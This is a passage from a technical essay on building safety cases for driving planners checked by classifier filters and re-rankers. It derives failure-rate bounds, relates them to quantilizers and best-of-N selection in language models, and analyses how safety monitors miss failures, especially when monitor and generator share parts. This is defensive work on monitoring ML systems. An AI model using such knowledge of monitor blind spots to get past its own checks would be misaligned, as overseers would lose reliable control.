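With n = 1, this reduces to the formula for a filter with a fallback. With n = 2, it gives 0.0000102, so one extra attempt gives almost all of the gain. Iyengar proves the equivalent formula for a language model that submits a randomly chosen accepted answer, and counts it as a failure if no answer is accepted.

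However, regenerating outputs cannot eliminate the classifier's misses. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this point in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* about programs that a model regenerates until one passes a test. The chance that a wrong program passes stays the same however many times the model tries, which limits the accuracy of the final answer.

The formula assumes that the candidates are independent and that p, s and f are the same in every scene, but driving scenes differ far too much for that. Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 has only unsafe candidates and every other scene has only safe ones, so p is still 0.0001. In a scene with only unsafe candidates, a filter that catches each one with probability 0.9 has only about a 0.1% chance of rejecting all 64. It nearly always accepts an unsafe candidate, and the failure rate rises back to almost 0.0001. Going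 to the fallback after the first rejection would keep it at 0.00002.

In this example, the failure rate is lowest with two attempts, at about 0.000019, and a third attempt raises it to 0.000027. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern in code generation when they included a penalty for wrong programs that passed the tests. The best number of attempts was often below 10, and it could be zero when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a correct one. They suggest that problems needing many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a wrong program is more likely to pass the tests.

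Assuming that all problems are equally hard can greatly overstate the chance that repeated attempts produce a correct answer. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of problems. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

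An engineer who knows the acceptance rate but not the sensitivity can replace p(1 − s) with p, since the filter cannot accept more unsafe candidates than the planner proposes:

failure rate ≤ p / A

This gives a limit of 0.000101, so a filter that accepts 99% of candidates can barely raise the failure rate, provided its acceptance rate is the same in every scene. An overall average can hide scenes where the filter does much worse. Suppose 1% of candidates are unsafe in 1% of scenes, and in exactly those scenes the filter rejects every safe candidate and accepts every unsafe one. The overall acceptance rate is still 99%, but with 64 candidates the car collides in about 0.47% of all scenes, 47 times the limit.

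### A re-ranker

A re-ranker always emits something, so its failure rate contains no acceptance rate and no fallback. The result depends on how it chooses. If the pool holds n independent candidates, each unsafe with probability p, then:

- A re-ranker that always finds a safe candidate when there is one fails only if all n are unsafe, with probability p<sup>n</sup>.
- A re-ranker that chooses at random fails with probability p.
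- A re-ranker that always prefers an unsafe candidate when there is one fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is at most np.

With 64 candidates, these come to 10<sup>−256</sup>, 0.0001 and about 0.0064. The same planner with the same pool could therefore almost never fail, or could fail about 64 times as often as before.

The proof of the np bound takes two lines:

- The car can drive an unsafe candidate only if the pool contains at least one.
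- The chance that at least one of n candidates is unsafe is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is np.

Neither line assumes that the candidates fail independently or have equal chances of being unsafe, provided that p is the average of those chances. That makes np far more dependable than p<sup>n</sup>, which cannot be relied on when the candidates share a cause of failure. For example, if the planner has not detected a cyclist, all 64 trajectories may hit the cyclist. In the extreme case, the candidates in each scene are either all safe or all unsafe, so the choice makes no difference and the best, random and worst re-rankers all fail at rate p.

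The size of p limits the bound's usefulness, because p here must be the unsafe share of the whole pool. With MeanFuser's 8.4% and a pool of 8, np is 0.67, so the bound guarantees only that failures occur in at most about two thirds of scenes.

The same bound holds for language models that generate several answers and return the one with the highest score. *BOND* (2024), which trains a model to imitate the best of N samples, derives the exact distribution of the selected answer. Selection makes any particular answer at most N times as likely. A re-ranker also cannot output a trajectory that the planner never proposed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of selecting a rare bad output therefore depends on its original probability and the number of samples the system draws.

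An engineer with some data on the scores can make a better estimate than np. Iyengar sorts candidates into bins by score and calculates how often the selected candidate comes from each bin. As the pool grows, the selected candidate comes from the top bin more often, so the failure rate approaches the fraction of candidates in that bin that are unsafe, and how well the scorer separates the other candidates matters less.

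For example, suppose a re-ranker gives most unsafe candidates low scores but puts a fifth of them in the top 1%. Unsafe candidates then make up 0.2% of the top 1%, twenty times their share of the pool. With 64 independent candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% in 47% of scenes. The failure rate is about 0.001, ten times that of a random choice, from a re-ranker that recognises four unsafe candidates out of five. (Why scorers come to put bad candidates at the top is a matter of selection bias.)

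Choosing the top-scoring answer beats filtering on some tasks but not others. Iyengar compared the two methods on language models' answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Picking the answer with the highest combined score reached 86–93% on MATH-500, against about 81% for filtering with language-model judges. On GPQA it reached about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge's verdict.

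### Quantilizers and a safer way to choose

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a related bound for a different selection method, the quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, and ranks them by a score that may be wrong. It then picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. According to MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2015), the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution when choosing from the top 10%, and at most 100 times when choosing from the top 1%.

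A quantilizer chooses any action at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). If no action has a negative cost, the quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. When a collision has a cost of 1 and anything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the failure rate. Taking the best of 64 candidates has the same worst-case factor as a quantilizer with q = 1/64.

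The comparison suggests a way to lower the limit without learning anything about the scorer. Let the re-ranker pick at random from its k highest-scoring candidates. The chance of an unsafe choice is the number of unsafe candidates among those k, divided by k. That number cannot exceed the number in the whole pool, which averages np, so

failure rate ≤ np / k

Choosing at random among the top 8 of 64 candidates reduces the bound on the failure rate from 64p to 8p, or 0.0008. With k = 1 the formula gives the ordinary re-ranker's bound, and with k = n it gives the failure rate of a random choice. Like the np bound, it holds even if the candidates are not independent.

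The price is a lower average score and, for a car, more switching between plans unless the developers hold each random choice for longer.

Adding the planner's own probability to the score does not lower the worst-case failure rate. If nothing is known about the scorer, its errors could outweigh the planner's preference. Carey similarly notes that algorithms that maximise a weighted sum of imitation and score can do arbitrarily badly when the hidden costs have no limit.

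A worst-case guarantee does not ensure good average results. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores, and they beat full optimisation on all three. One quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation of human demonstrations in the hopping-robot task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was Video Pinball, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee.

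MIRI also notes that the guarantee depends heavily on the choice of distribution and that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Both problems apply to a planner, because its pool can be trusted only as far as somebody has measured p, and the car chooses again at every planning cycle. If a pass includes 100 choices from pools of 64, the worst-case limit for the pass is 6,400 times the unsafe share per plan. That share must also be measured in the situations the re-ranked car gets into, which may differ from those in the old logs.

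### Limits for an unknown classifier

Sometimes the engineer has no trustworthy value for s or f, perhaps because the classifier comes from a supplier or nobody has tested it on this planner. The safety case can then use only limits that hold however badly the classifier performs.

| Arrangement | Failure rate at most | Illustrative value | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with a fallback | p + h | 0.0011 | h is a ceiling for every scene where the filter might reject |
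| Filter with a fallback, known rejection rate | p + Rh | 0.00011 | Same ceiling, and R comes from the scenes the car will meet |
| Filter that asks again, known acceptance rate | p / A | 0.00010 | Independent candidates and the same acceptance rate in every scene |
| Filter that asks again | np + h | 0.0074 | p covers the whole pool, and h is a ceiling for every scene |
| Re-ranker | np | 0.0064 | p covers the whole pool |

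In the filter rows, h must be an upper bound rather than an average, because an unknown filter might reject outputs mostly in scenes where stopping is most dangerous. The third row has the lowest value, but its requirements are the least believable. An assessor should not accept it without seeing acceptance rates for each type of scene.

The second row is the most useful. Logs of the filter's interventions supply R, so nobody has to label trajectories as safe or unsafe. In the old test, 4 collisions in 100,000 passes put p below about 0.0000915 with 95% confidence, slightly under the limit of 0.0001. If the filter rejects 1% of picks, the claim of fewer than 1 collision in 10,000 passes still holds as long as h stays below about 0.0008, ignoring the uncertainty in R and h themselves. The stop in the running example has an h of 0.001, which is slightly too high. A somewhat safer stop would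 preserve the old claim without any evidence about the filter's sensitivity, but the safety case could not then claim any improvement from the filter.

The old test doesn't help in this way with a re-ranker. With 64 candidates, the bound np meets the claim of 1 in 10,000 only if p, the unsafe share of the pool, is below about 1.6 in a million. Instead of estimating that share, the engineer can more easily simulate every candidate in each logged pool and count the pools that contain at least one unsafe candidate. No re-ranker can fail in a larger share of those scenes. If about 30,000 independent scenes contain no unsafe candidates, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenes have one.

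The same simulations show how many scenes have only unsafe candidates, and no re-ranker can fail in fewer scenes than that. A planner with as many unsafe proposals as MeanFuser is unlikely to pass the 30,000-scene test, so the claim then has to depend on evidence about the re-ranker's mistakes.

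## Measuring the classifier on the outputs it will have to judge

A supplier may describe a trajectory classifier as 99.5% accurate, but the failure-rate formulas need its sensitivity, which can be far lower. If 1 pick in 10,000 is unsafe, a classifier that accepts everything is 99.99% accurate but catches no unsafe picks, so its sensitivity is zero. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) caution in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that accuracy can mislead when a dataset is unbalanced, as it is here.

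A sensitivity measured on the supplier's unsafe trajectories can also be wrong for this planner. Suppose 90% of the supplier's unsafe test cases are blatant, such as driving into a wall, and the classifier catches 99% of them. The other 10% are subtle, such as pulling out a second too late, and it catches 60% of those. Its overall sensitivity is 95%. But a decent planner rarely chooses a path into a wall. If 90% of its unsafe choices are subtle, the same classifier catches only 64% of its unsafe choices overall. With the other illustrative values unchanged, the car would collide about three times as often as the supplier's figure implies.

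*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* likewise gives no guarantee that a monitoring method's measured performance will be similar with a different model or in a different setting. The engineer therefore has to measure sensitivity on unsafe outputs from this planner, in scenes like those the car will encounter.

Which outputs engineers should test the classifier on depends on how they attached it. For a filter with a fallback, they have to measure sensitivity on the unsafe outputs that the system originally picked. If the filter instead replaces a rejected output with another candidate, they also have to measure it on the rest of the pool. A re-ranker has to be tested on whole pools, because an unsafe candidate does harm only if it outranks the safe ones in its pool.

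### How many unsafe cases the test needs

A classifier that catches 99% of unsafe picks has a 0.99<sup>n</sup> chance of catching n independent ones in a row, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A less sensitive classifier would have an even lower chance, so catching all 299 shows with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is at least 99%. The planner makes about one unsafe pick in 10,000 decisions, so collecting 299 of them takes about 3 million decisions.

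| Sensitivity to show, with 95% confidence | Unsafe cases if the classifier misses none | Unsafe cases if it misses one | Decisions needed with no miss, at 1 unsafe pick in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 290,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 3 million |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 30 million |

The old test of 100,000 passes contains 4 collisions. Even if the filter rejects all four of those picks, the engineer can be 95% confident only that its sensitivity exceeds 47%.

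The engineer has to fix the number of permitted misses before the test starts. An engineer who plans for 299 cases with no misses, sees a miss and then extends the test to 473 cases has given the classifier two chances to pass, so the confidence falls below 95%.

The cases must also be independent. Sixty trajectories that hit the same undetected cyclist are closer to one case than to sixty. The same applies to successive plans in a single pass. Counting scenes is therefore safer than counting trajectories.

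Unsafe candidates are much easier to find in the pool of proposals than among the planner's picks. With 8 proposals per scene and MeanFuser's rate of 8.4%, about 450 scenes would supply 299 proposals that fail the collision check, although many would come from the same scenes. These proposals are useful for testing a re-ranker. They are poor evidence about a filter that judges only the original picks, because the planner did not pick most of them and the filter would never receive those.

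The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure because safe picks are plentiful. If the true rate is 1%, the 100,000 logged passes are enough to estimate it to within about 0.06 percentage points.

### Substitutes for rare failures

Few developers will run 3 million decisions for every version of a filter, so most will create unsafe cases artificially. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues compare this to fault injection, an established practice of breaking a system on purpose to see whether its protections work. Researchers corrupt images or use driving simulators to vary the weather and light. Developers then have to argue in the safety case that the sensitivity they measured on artificial cases carries over to real ones.

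Simulating difficult scenes preserves the most important feature of the real cases, which is that the unsafe picks come from this planner. The engineer has to show that simulated sensor data leads the planner into the same mistakes as real data, and has to correct for the mix of scenes. If half the simulated failures involve cyclists but only a tenth of real ones would, the engineer should report sensitivity separately for cyclists and weight it by a tenth. The weights are shares of failures, not of distance driven, and they are hard to estimate for rare events. For *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset of unusual situations, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched about 6.4 million miles of driving logs for such events. Their automated search kept 0.1% of the miles, and human review reduced that to 0.03%.

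A second substitute is to move a safe trajectory until it becomes unsafe. Li and colleagues did this to train their scorers, because a competent planner produces few examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe. They shifted the recorded human path sideways towards the road edge, or stretched it forwards towards the vehicle ahead. Each set of altered paths contains one near miss and three violations. In the forward set, the near miss leaves half a metre between the bumpers, and the violations overlap the other vehicle by 0.2, 0.6 and 1 metre. They kept each altered path no longer than the longest one the planner had proposed for that scene.

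The designed samples reduced the share of scenes where the scorer chose a trajectory that broke a pass-or-fail rule from 3.70% to 3.35%. An equal number of random samples barely helped. On DiffusionDrive, road-boundary compliance rose from 97.52 to 97.54 with random samples and to 97.70 with designed ones. Cases near the boundary evidently contain information that ordinary ones lack, which makes them good test cases too. But the engineer decides how many of them are 20 centimetres over the line, so the classifier's miss rate on them doesn't measure how often it would miss the planner's own mistakes. The safety case would have to show that the designed samples resemble the planner's unsafe choices in shape, speed and distance from the boundary. It would also have to use a different recipe for testing than for training, because the classifier may have learned only to recognise the training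 recipe.

### Training a monitor on degraded images

A third substitute is to degrade the input instead of the trajectory. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) used degraded data both to train and to test a monitor intended to detect changes in operating conditions that invalidate a safety case.

One study started with a neural network that reads speed-limit signs and gets 98% of 4,110 test images right. The study then added haze to the images, to imitate fog or spray, and blur, to imitate rain or grease on the lens. Five levels of each gave 25 combinations, and applying every combination to every image produced 102,750 images. After the first batch was inspected, the strongest settings were reduced to avoid unrealistic pictures.

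Next they measured the sign reader's accuracy on each of the 25 datasets and used it to label each dataset as a whole with an operating mode. The 15 datasets with at least 70% accuracy were labelled for normal driving, the seven with 40% to 70% for a lower top speed, and the three below 40% for handing over to a human or stopping. A second neural network learned to predict the mode from a single image and was right for 92% of the test images.

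That is a good result for recognising bad viewing conditions, but it doesn't measure sensitivity to wrong outputs. Every image took the label of its dataset, so if the sign reader got 75% of a dataset right, the 25% it misread still counted as normal driving. A monitor that always predicted normal driving would have scored 60%. Because Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded images before splitting them, nearly every sign in the test set also appeared in the training set with other amounts of haze and blur. The 92% may therefore be too high for new signs, and it doesn't cover degradation other than haze and blur.

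Vardal and colleagues describe the work as an initial demonstration. They plan to study whether their perturbations reflect real conditions, which are seldom uniform across an image. They also note that different thresholds could produce more missed hazards or more false warnings, and that people may ignore or switch off a monitor that warns too often.

An engineer could adapt the method to measure a filter by degrading the planner's inputs and labelling each resulting pick separately as safe or unsafe. The safety case would then need evidence that real fog leads this planner to the same kinds of bad picks as artificial haze. A few hundred recorded drives in real fog would help check this, even if they contain too few failures to measure the filter's sensitivity directly.

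### Labelling trajectories that the car never drove

All these tests require knowing which trajectories are unsafe. If the filter rejects a pull-out and the car stops behind the van, nobody finds out whether the pull-out would have caused a collision, so a simulation, a rule or a human rater has to label it.

Simulation produces the most labels. NAVSIM, the benchmark Li and colleagues used, receives each candidate as eight positions over four seconds. A simulated controller steers a simplified car along these positions, and NAVSIM scores the path the car actually takes. Li and colleagues found that the controller can entirely smooth out a planned excursion of 7 centimetres over the road edge. Because the collision and road-boundary checks are pass-or-fail, two paths a few centimetres apart can receive opposite labels.

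The label of a trajectory near the boundary between passing and failing depends as much on the simulated controller as on the planner. An engineer can repeat each simulation with slightly different tyre grip, controller settings and traffic timing, and report the trajectories whose labels change as a separate group. Accepting a trajectory that fails in one of ten variations is a less serious mistake for the filter than accepting one that fails in all ten.

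Even a low rate of label errors matters because unsafe picks are so rare. If the simulation wrongly fails 1 safe pick in 10,000, about half of the picks labelled unsafe will really be safe. A good filter will accept most of these, so its measured sensitivity will be not much above 50%. At that rate, 3 million decisions would yield only about 600 picks labelled unsafe, few enough for engineers to review by hand. The opposite error, an unsafe pick labelled safe, is much harder to find because it is among the nearly 3 million picks labelled safe.

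Rules are easier to inspect. A simple one might label a trajectory unsafe if it brings the car within 30 centimetres of another vehicle. Wang, Zhou and colleagues use a graded rule in *REDOUBT*, a system for checking driving planners. They cover the car's outline with circles and measure the distance from each one to the nearest obstacle. The penalty is zero while that distance exceeds the circle's radius and grows exponentially as the distance falls below it. This gives neighbouring trajectories similar scores, though they still apply a threshold to turn the penalty into a training label.

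Rules fail in situations they weren't written for. Xu and colleagues point out that calculating collisions requires the positions and future paths of other road users, which are impractical to obtain for something like a flock of birds. They add that a car may reasonably go partly off the road in an emergency, but NAVSIM's score penalises this heavily. If the classifier learned from the same rule used to test it, the test measures how well it imitates the rule, and a perfect score would not show that the rule identifies dangerous trajectories.

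Human raters can judge the birds and the emergency swerve. For Waymo's dataset of 4,021 driving segments, raters first chose the moment when a critical event became visible. A model generated up to 64 trajectories from that moment, and software reduced them to a varied set of usually fewer than 12. Raters then picked three, including at least one they considered appropriate. Each of the three started with 10 points. Raters deducted 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving. They could deduct more when several problems occurred together.

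Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible trajectory. If their rules were applied literally, a trajectory whose only fault was a collision would score 8. Raters presumably do not apply the rules this way, but an engineer who copies the procedure should record the safety judgement separately from the total.

The published ratings cannot directly supply a filter's sensitivity because the rated trajectories, three in each of 479 segments (1,437 in all), came from a different generator. Xu and colleagues provide a way to score new trajectories by comparing them with the rated ones. At speeds of about 40 km/h or more, a new trajectory receives a rated trajectory's full score at three seconds if the two are within 1 metre of each other sideways and 4 metres lengthways at that time. They make a similar comparison at five seconds with wider margins and average the two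 scores. Outside the margins the score decays, but it never falls below 4.

This scoring is reasonable for comparing planners but too coarse to use as a safety label, because a path that scrapes the delivery van can be well within a metre of one that clears it. A trajectory far from all three rated ones also gets a 4, whether it is dangerous or a sensible option that nobody rated.

| Source of label | Best use | Likely mistakes | What the safety case has to argue |
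|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Millions of ordinary decisions | Wrong labels near the boundary, or traffic that fails to react | The simulated car and traffic move enough like real ones |
| Rules | Repeatable checks of distances and road edges | Ignoring unlisted obstacles and penalising necessary swerves | The rule identifies real danger, and the classifier did not learn from it |
| Human raters | Unusual scenes that need judgement | Misjudging small gaps, or mixing safety with driving style | Raters agree with one another about safety |

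Most of the planner's labels probably have to come from simulation, with human raters reviewing every unsafe label and a sample of the rest. But the raters are not a fully independent check. Waymo's raters compared each candidate with the recorded movements of other road users, so their labels, like the simulated ones, depended on a guess about how an oncoming driver would have reacted to a pull-out that never happened.

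### Measuring the effect on the whole system

Even an exact sensitivity leaves out the consequences of false alarms. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* includes them in its safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. The paper scores each moment of a drive for safety and for progress on the mission, then adds up each score over the rest of the drive. The safety gain compares the safety totals with and without the monitor, and the availability cost does the same for the mission totals. The residual hazard compares the monitored system's safety total with a perfect model's.

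With the illustrative values used for the planner, the filter has a safety gain of 0.00008 and a residual hazard of 0.00002. If each needless stop means losing the whole pass, the filter reduces availability by about 0.01. The stricter filter from the earlier calculation, with a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, has a safety gain of only about 0.00005 and reduces availability five times as much.

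The measures can also weight errors differently. It is less dangerous for a detector to miss a pedestrian on the pavement than one in the road, but a plain miss rate counts both errors equally.

Nobody can predict how every drive will unfold, so researchers use approximations. A common one for image classifiers gives a safety score of 0 when the monitor accepts a wrong answer and 1 in every other case. This counts every rejection as perfectly safe, which assumes a fallback hazard of zero. Engineers should check for this assumption before applying a high published safety gain to a car whose fallback is to stop in traffic.

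### Unfamiliar inputs and unsafe outputs

Many monitors sold or published as safety checks detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs that differ from the training data, rather than failures. A planner may handle an unfamiliar street well and fail on a familiar one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that classifiers often get some of their own training examples wrong. Out-of-distribution detection is still attractive when unsafe cases are scarce, because it doesn't require any examples of failure.

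Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors by the incorrect predictions they discard. In experiments on popular datasets, they found that very good detection of unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety.

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) gives each monitor two scores, one for recognising unfamiliar images and one for stopping the classifier from giving a wrong answer. If a monitor flags a familiar image that the classifier has misread, that counts as a false alarm in the first score and a success in the second. Across 79 datasets of noisy, altered or otherwise unfamiliar images, the three monitors in the benchmark were no more accurate than a random one. Newer monitors may do better, but this result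 is a good reason to ask for the second score.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* limits unfamiliar-input monitors to inputs within the intended operating domain. It uses a second type of monitor for conditions outside that domain and a third for signs that the model itself is making an error. The detection rates of the first two types don't belong in the formulas as sensitivity, but these monitors can still be useful. For instance, a safety case that relies on the old test results benefits from a check that the car is in the kind of place where the tests took place.

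Wang and colleagues tested both approaches on driving planners. They counted the more common half of the scenario types in the nuPlan dataset as familiar, which covered 95% of the data. In one familiar scenario, a left turn in dense traffic, the planner chose a trajectory that led to a collision. They conclude that a monitor should inspect both the scene and the planned output, and their combined system reached a recall of 90.5%. However, they counted an unfamiliar scene as potentially unsafe even if the car committed no violation in it. Such scenes contributed 10.7 of the 90.5 percentage points, so the recall is not the share of collisions the system detected.

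Wang and colleagues' collision results are more informative. With the threshold set to catch 95% of at-fault collisions, the output check also flagged 63% of collision-free cases when the simulated traffic ignored the car, and 58% when the traffic reacted to it. These rates are averages over four planners, and they were lower than those of the method used for comparison. If the 58% rate applied to the planner in the running example, the filter would interrupt more than half of all passes. The car would then be safer with the filter only if the fallback collided less than about 1.6 times in 10,000 uses, and the controlled stop in the example collides 10 times in 10,000.

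## Checking whether the generator and the classifier fail together

Collecting 299 unsafe picks from a good planner takes about 3 million decisions. It is easier to measure the planner's and the filter's failure rates separately, on whatever scenes are convenient, and multiply them, but the result is valid only if the filter is no more likely to fail in scenes where the planner fails. Some scenes are hard for both, so if each fails in about 1 scene in 10,000, the engineer can't assume that they fail together in only about 1 in 100 million.

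Suppose that 0.1% of scenes are hard, for example because a cyclist is riding without lights at dusk. In a hard scene, the planner has a 10% chance of picking an unsafe trajectory, and the filter has a 10% chance of accepting an unsafe trajectory if it receives one. In an easy scene, both chances are 0.001%. Within each kind of scene, the two failures are independent.

| | Hard scenes | Easy scenes | All scenes |
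|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes | 0.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Chance that the planner fails | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 |
| Chance that the filter fails | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 |
| Chance that both fail | 0.01 | 0.0000000001 | 0.00001 |

Multiplying the overall failure rates of the generator and the classifier gives about 1 joint failure in 83 million scenes. The true rate is about 1 in 100,000, roughly 800 times higher, and nearly all the joint failures happen in hard scenes.

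The same problem affects the filter's sensitivity. About 91% of the planner's failures occur in hard scenes, where the filter misses one unsafe trajectory in ten, so it misses about 9% of the unsafe trajectories the planner picks. A supplier who tested the filter on unsafe trajectories in randomly chosen scenes could truthfully report a sensitivity of 99.99%, but in this car it would be about 91%.

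Engineers could measure the 91% directly by testing the filter on this planner's own unsafe picks, but few have enough such picks. The figure also applies only to this planner and filter.

### Why some scenes are hard for both

The model behind this example comes from research on redundant software. Engineers had hoped that versions of the same program written by teams working separately would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, set out a probability model for errors that coincide. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the model through a difficulty function, θ(x), which is the probability that a program drawn at random from all those the teams might have written fails on input x. For the planner, x would be a scene.

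Two programs drawn independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system will meet gives

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product that the shortcut relies on. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. In the cyclist example, the variance accounts for 99.9% of the joint failures.

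A planner and a filter do different jobs, so they need not find the same scenes hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ<sub>A</sub>] × E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance is positive if scenes that are hard for the planner tend to be hard for the filter too, and negative if they tend to be easier for the filter. For example, if the filter's hard scenes were a different 0.1% from the planner's, such as streets with strong reflections from wet tarmac, the two would fail together in about 2 scenes in a billion, roughly a sixth of the product. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, so a safety case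 shouldn't rely on it.

The best-known experiment on this question supports adding a second component but not multiplying the two failure rates. As Littlewood and colleagues recount, John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them all on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. But groups of three versions that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some groups were less reliable than some single versions, so the average gain is a poor guide to any particular combination. Bloomfield and colleagues advise engineers not to assume independence and to base their judgment of the correlation on experimental data where possible.

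The formula also affects which filter to choose. Suppose a second filter fails ten times as often as the first overall, but with the same probability, 0.0011, in every scene, hard or easy. The planner and this filter would fail together in about 1 scene in 8 million, roughly 80 times less often than the planner and the first filter. If the two filters have similar false alarms, a developer who compares them by overall accuracy would choose the wrong one.

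In both versions of the model, the planner and the filter still fail independently within a scene, which is doubtful if they share parts. If the planner fails in hard scenes because an object detector misses the cyclist, and the filter relies on the same detector, the filter accepts the unsafe choice every time. Joint failures then rise to about 1 scene in 10,000, and the filter prevents only about 9% of the planner's failures.

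### Finding out what they share

An engineer can measure how much the filter's misses depend on the planner's failures by giving the filter the same kind of unsafe trajectory in every test scene, whatever the planner picked. The engineer could base these trajectories on the shifted paths that Li and colleagues used for training. The engineer then compares the filter's miss rate in scenes where the planner's pick was unsafe with its miss rate in the other scenes.

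Suppose the filter accepts 30 of 200 unsafe paths in the first group and 400 of 20,000 in the second. The miss rates are 15% and 2%, so the filter is more than seven times as likely to fail where the planner fails. With only 200 scenes in the first group, the 15% is uncertain, but the true rate is very unlikely to be as low as 2%. The recipe for making unsafe paths must be the same in both groups. If the paths in the first group are subtler, some of the difference in miss rates comes from the paths rather than the scenes.

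This comparison shows that the failures are related but not why. To find the cause, the engineer has to change one shared part at a time.

| Shared part | How it can cause a joint failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A dirty camera hides the cyclist from both | Block, delay or corrupt one sensor and count the scenes where both fail |
| Training data | Neither component has learned from enough cyclists at dusk | Check whether both fail more often on rare kinds of scene, then retrain one component with more examples of those scenes |
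| Backbone | A shared network leaves the cyclist out of the features that both use | Corrupt the shared features, and compare the classifier with one that has its own backbone |
| Labels | A simulator marks a dangerous trajectory as safe, and both learn from that label | Have people or a different simulator relabel a sample of picks that everything rated safe |

The most obvious remedy for the first cause is to give the classifier its own sensor. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may still detect the cyclist when the camera is dirty. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that different sensors mainly reduce joint physical failures, and that this benefit doesn't extend to design faults in the processing. If neither the planner nor the lidar-based classifier has learned about cyclists towing trailers, the separate sensor doesn't help.

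Shared training data is harder to avoid because developers usually have only one large set of driving logs. Splitting it between the planner and the classifier would leave each with less data and would not add any examples of cyclists at dusk. Collecting extra examples for the classifier, particularly of scenes the planner handles poorly, is probably better.

Sharing a backbone, the large network that turns sensor data into features for the other parts, saves computing time. In Rao and colleagues' design, one video encoder serves both the stage that corrects the trajectories and the scorer that chooses among them. To measure how much the scorer relied on the video, they withheld it from the scorer while leaving the corrected trajectories unchanged. The average PDMS of the chosen trajectories was 3.20 points higher with the video than without it (95% interval 2.57 to 3.78).

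The scorer depends heavily on features that the correction stage also uses. This isn't evidence that the two fail together, and the video clearly improves the scorer. To test for joint failure, the engineer would corrupt the features for both stages at once and count the scenes where the trajectories get worse but the scorer still rates them highly.

Label errors shared by the training and test data can also hide joint failures. If the simulator ignores flocks of birds, the planner learns to drive through them, the classifier learns to accept this, and the test counts the decision as correct. Human reviewers who sample the picks labelled safe should therefore start with unusual scenes.

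A joint failure can also come from the logic that connects the components. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in 2005 because their tanks had run dry, while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. A fault prevented a fuel-control computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate component monitored the fuel level and could generate a warning, but the flight warning computer ignored that warning unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby call this essentially a common-cause failure. A car would have a similar weakness if the filter's rejections took effect only when the planner reported low confidence.

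Safety standards have their own requirements for independence, but keeping the development teams apart does not prove that their products fail independently. Separating the teams can also do harm. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, an important defence against errors in the requirements.

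An assessor has good reason to ask about shared parts in a system like Waymo's. According to its public account, Waymo adapts a single foundation model, a large general-purpose model, into three components: the Driver, the Simulator that tests it, and the Critic that evaluates its driving. It then distils each into a smaller version. If the foundation model handles a kind of road user badly, all three components could in principle be affected. The Driver might misjudge that road user, the Simulator might seldom generate it, and the Critic might not flag the Driver's mistake.

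An assessor would ask what each component, including the onboard validation layer, takes from the shared model, and how often the components have failed in the same scenes. Sharing a model does not by itself show a fault in Waymo's system. The three components are trained differently after they leave the common model, and Waymo's record of real driving doesn't depend on the Simulator.

### Pairing a complex component with one that may be perfect

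Multiplication is still justified in the case already described, where one channel is so simple that an assessor can state a probability that it contains no fault. Littlewood and Rushby developed the argument after one of them had worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it contains no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might believe that it has no design faults.

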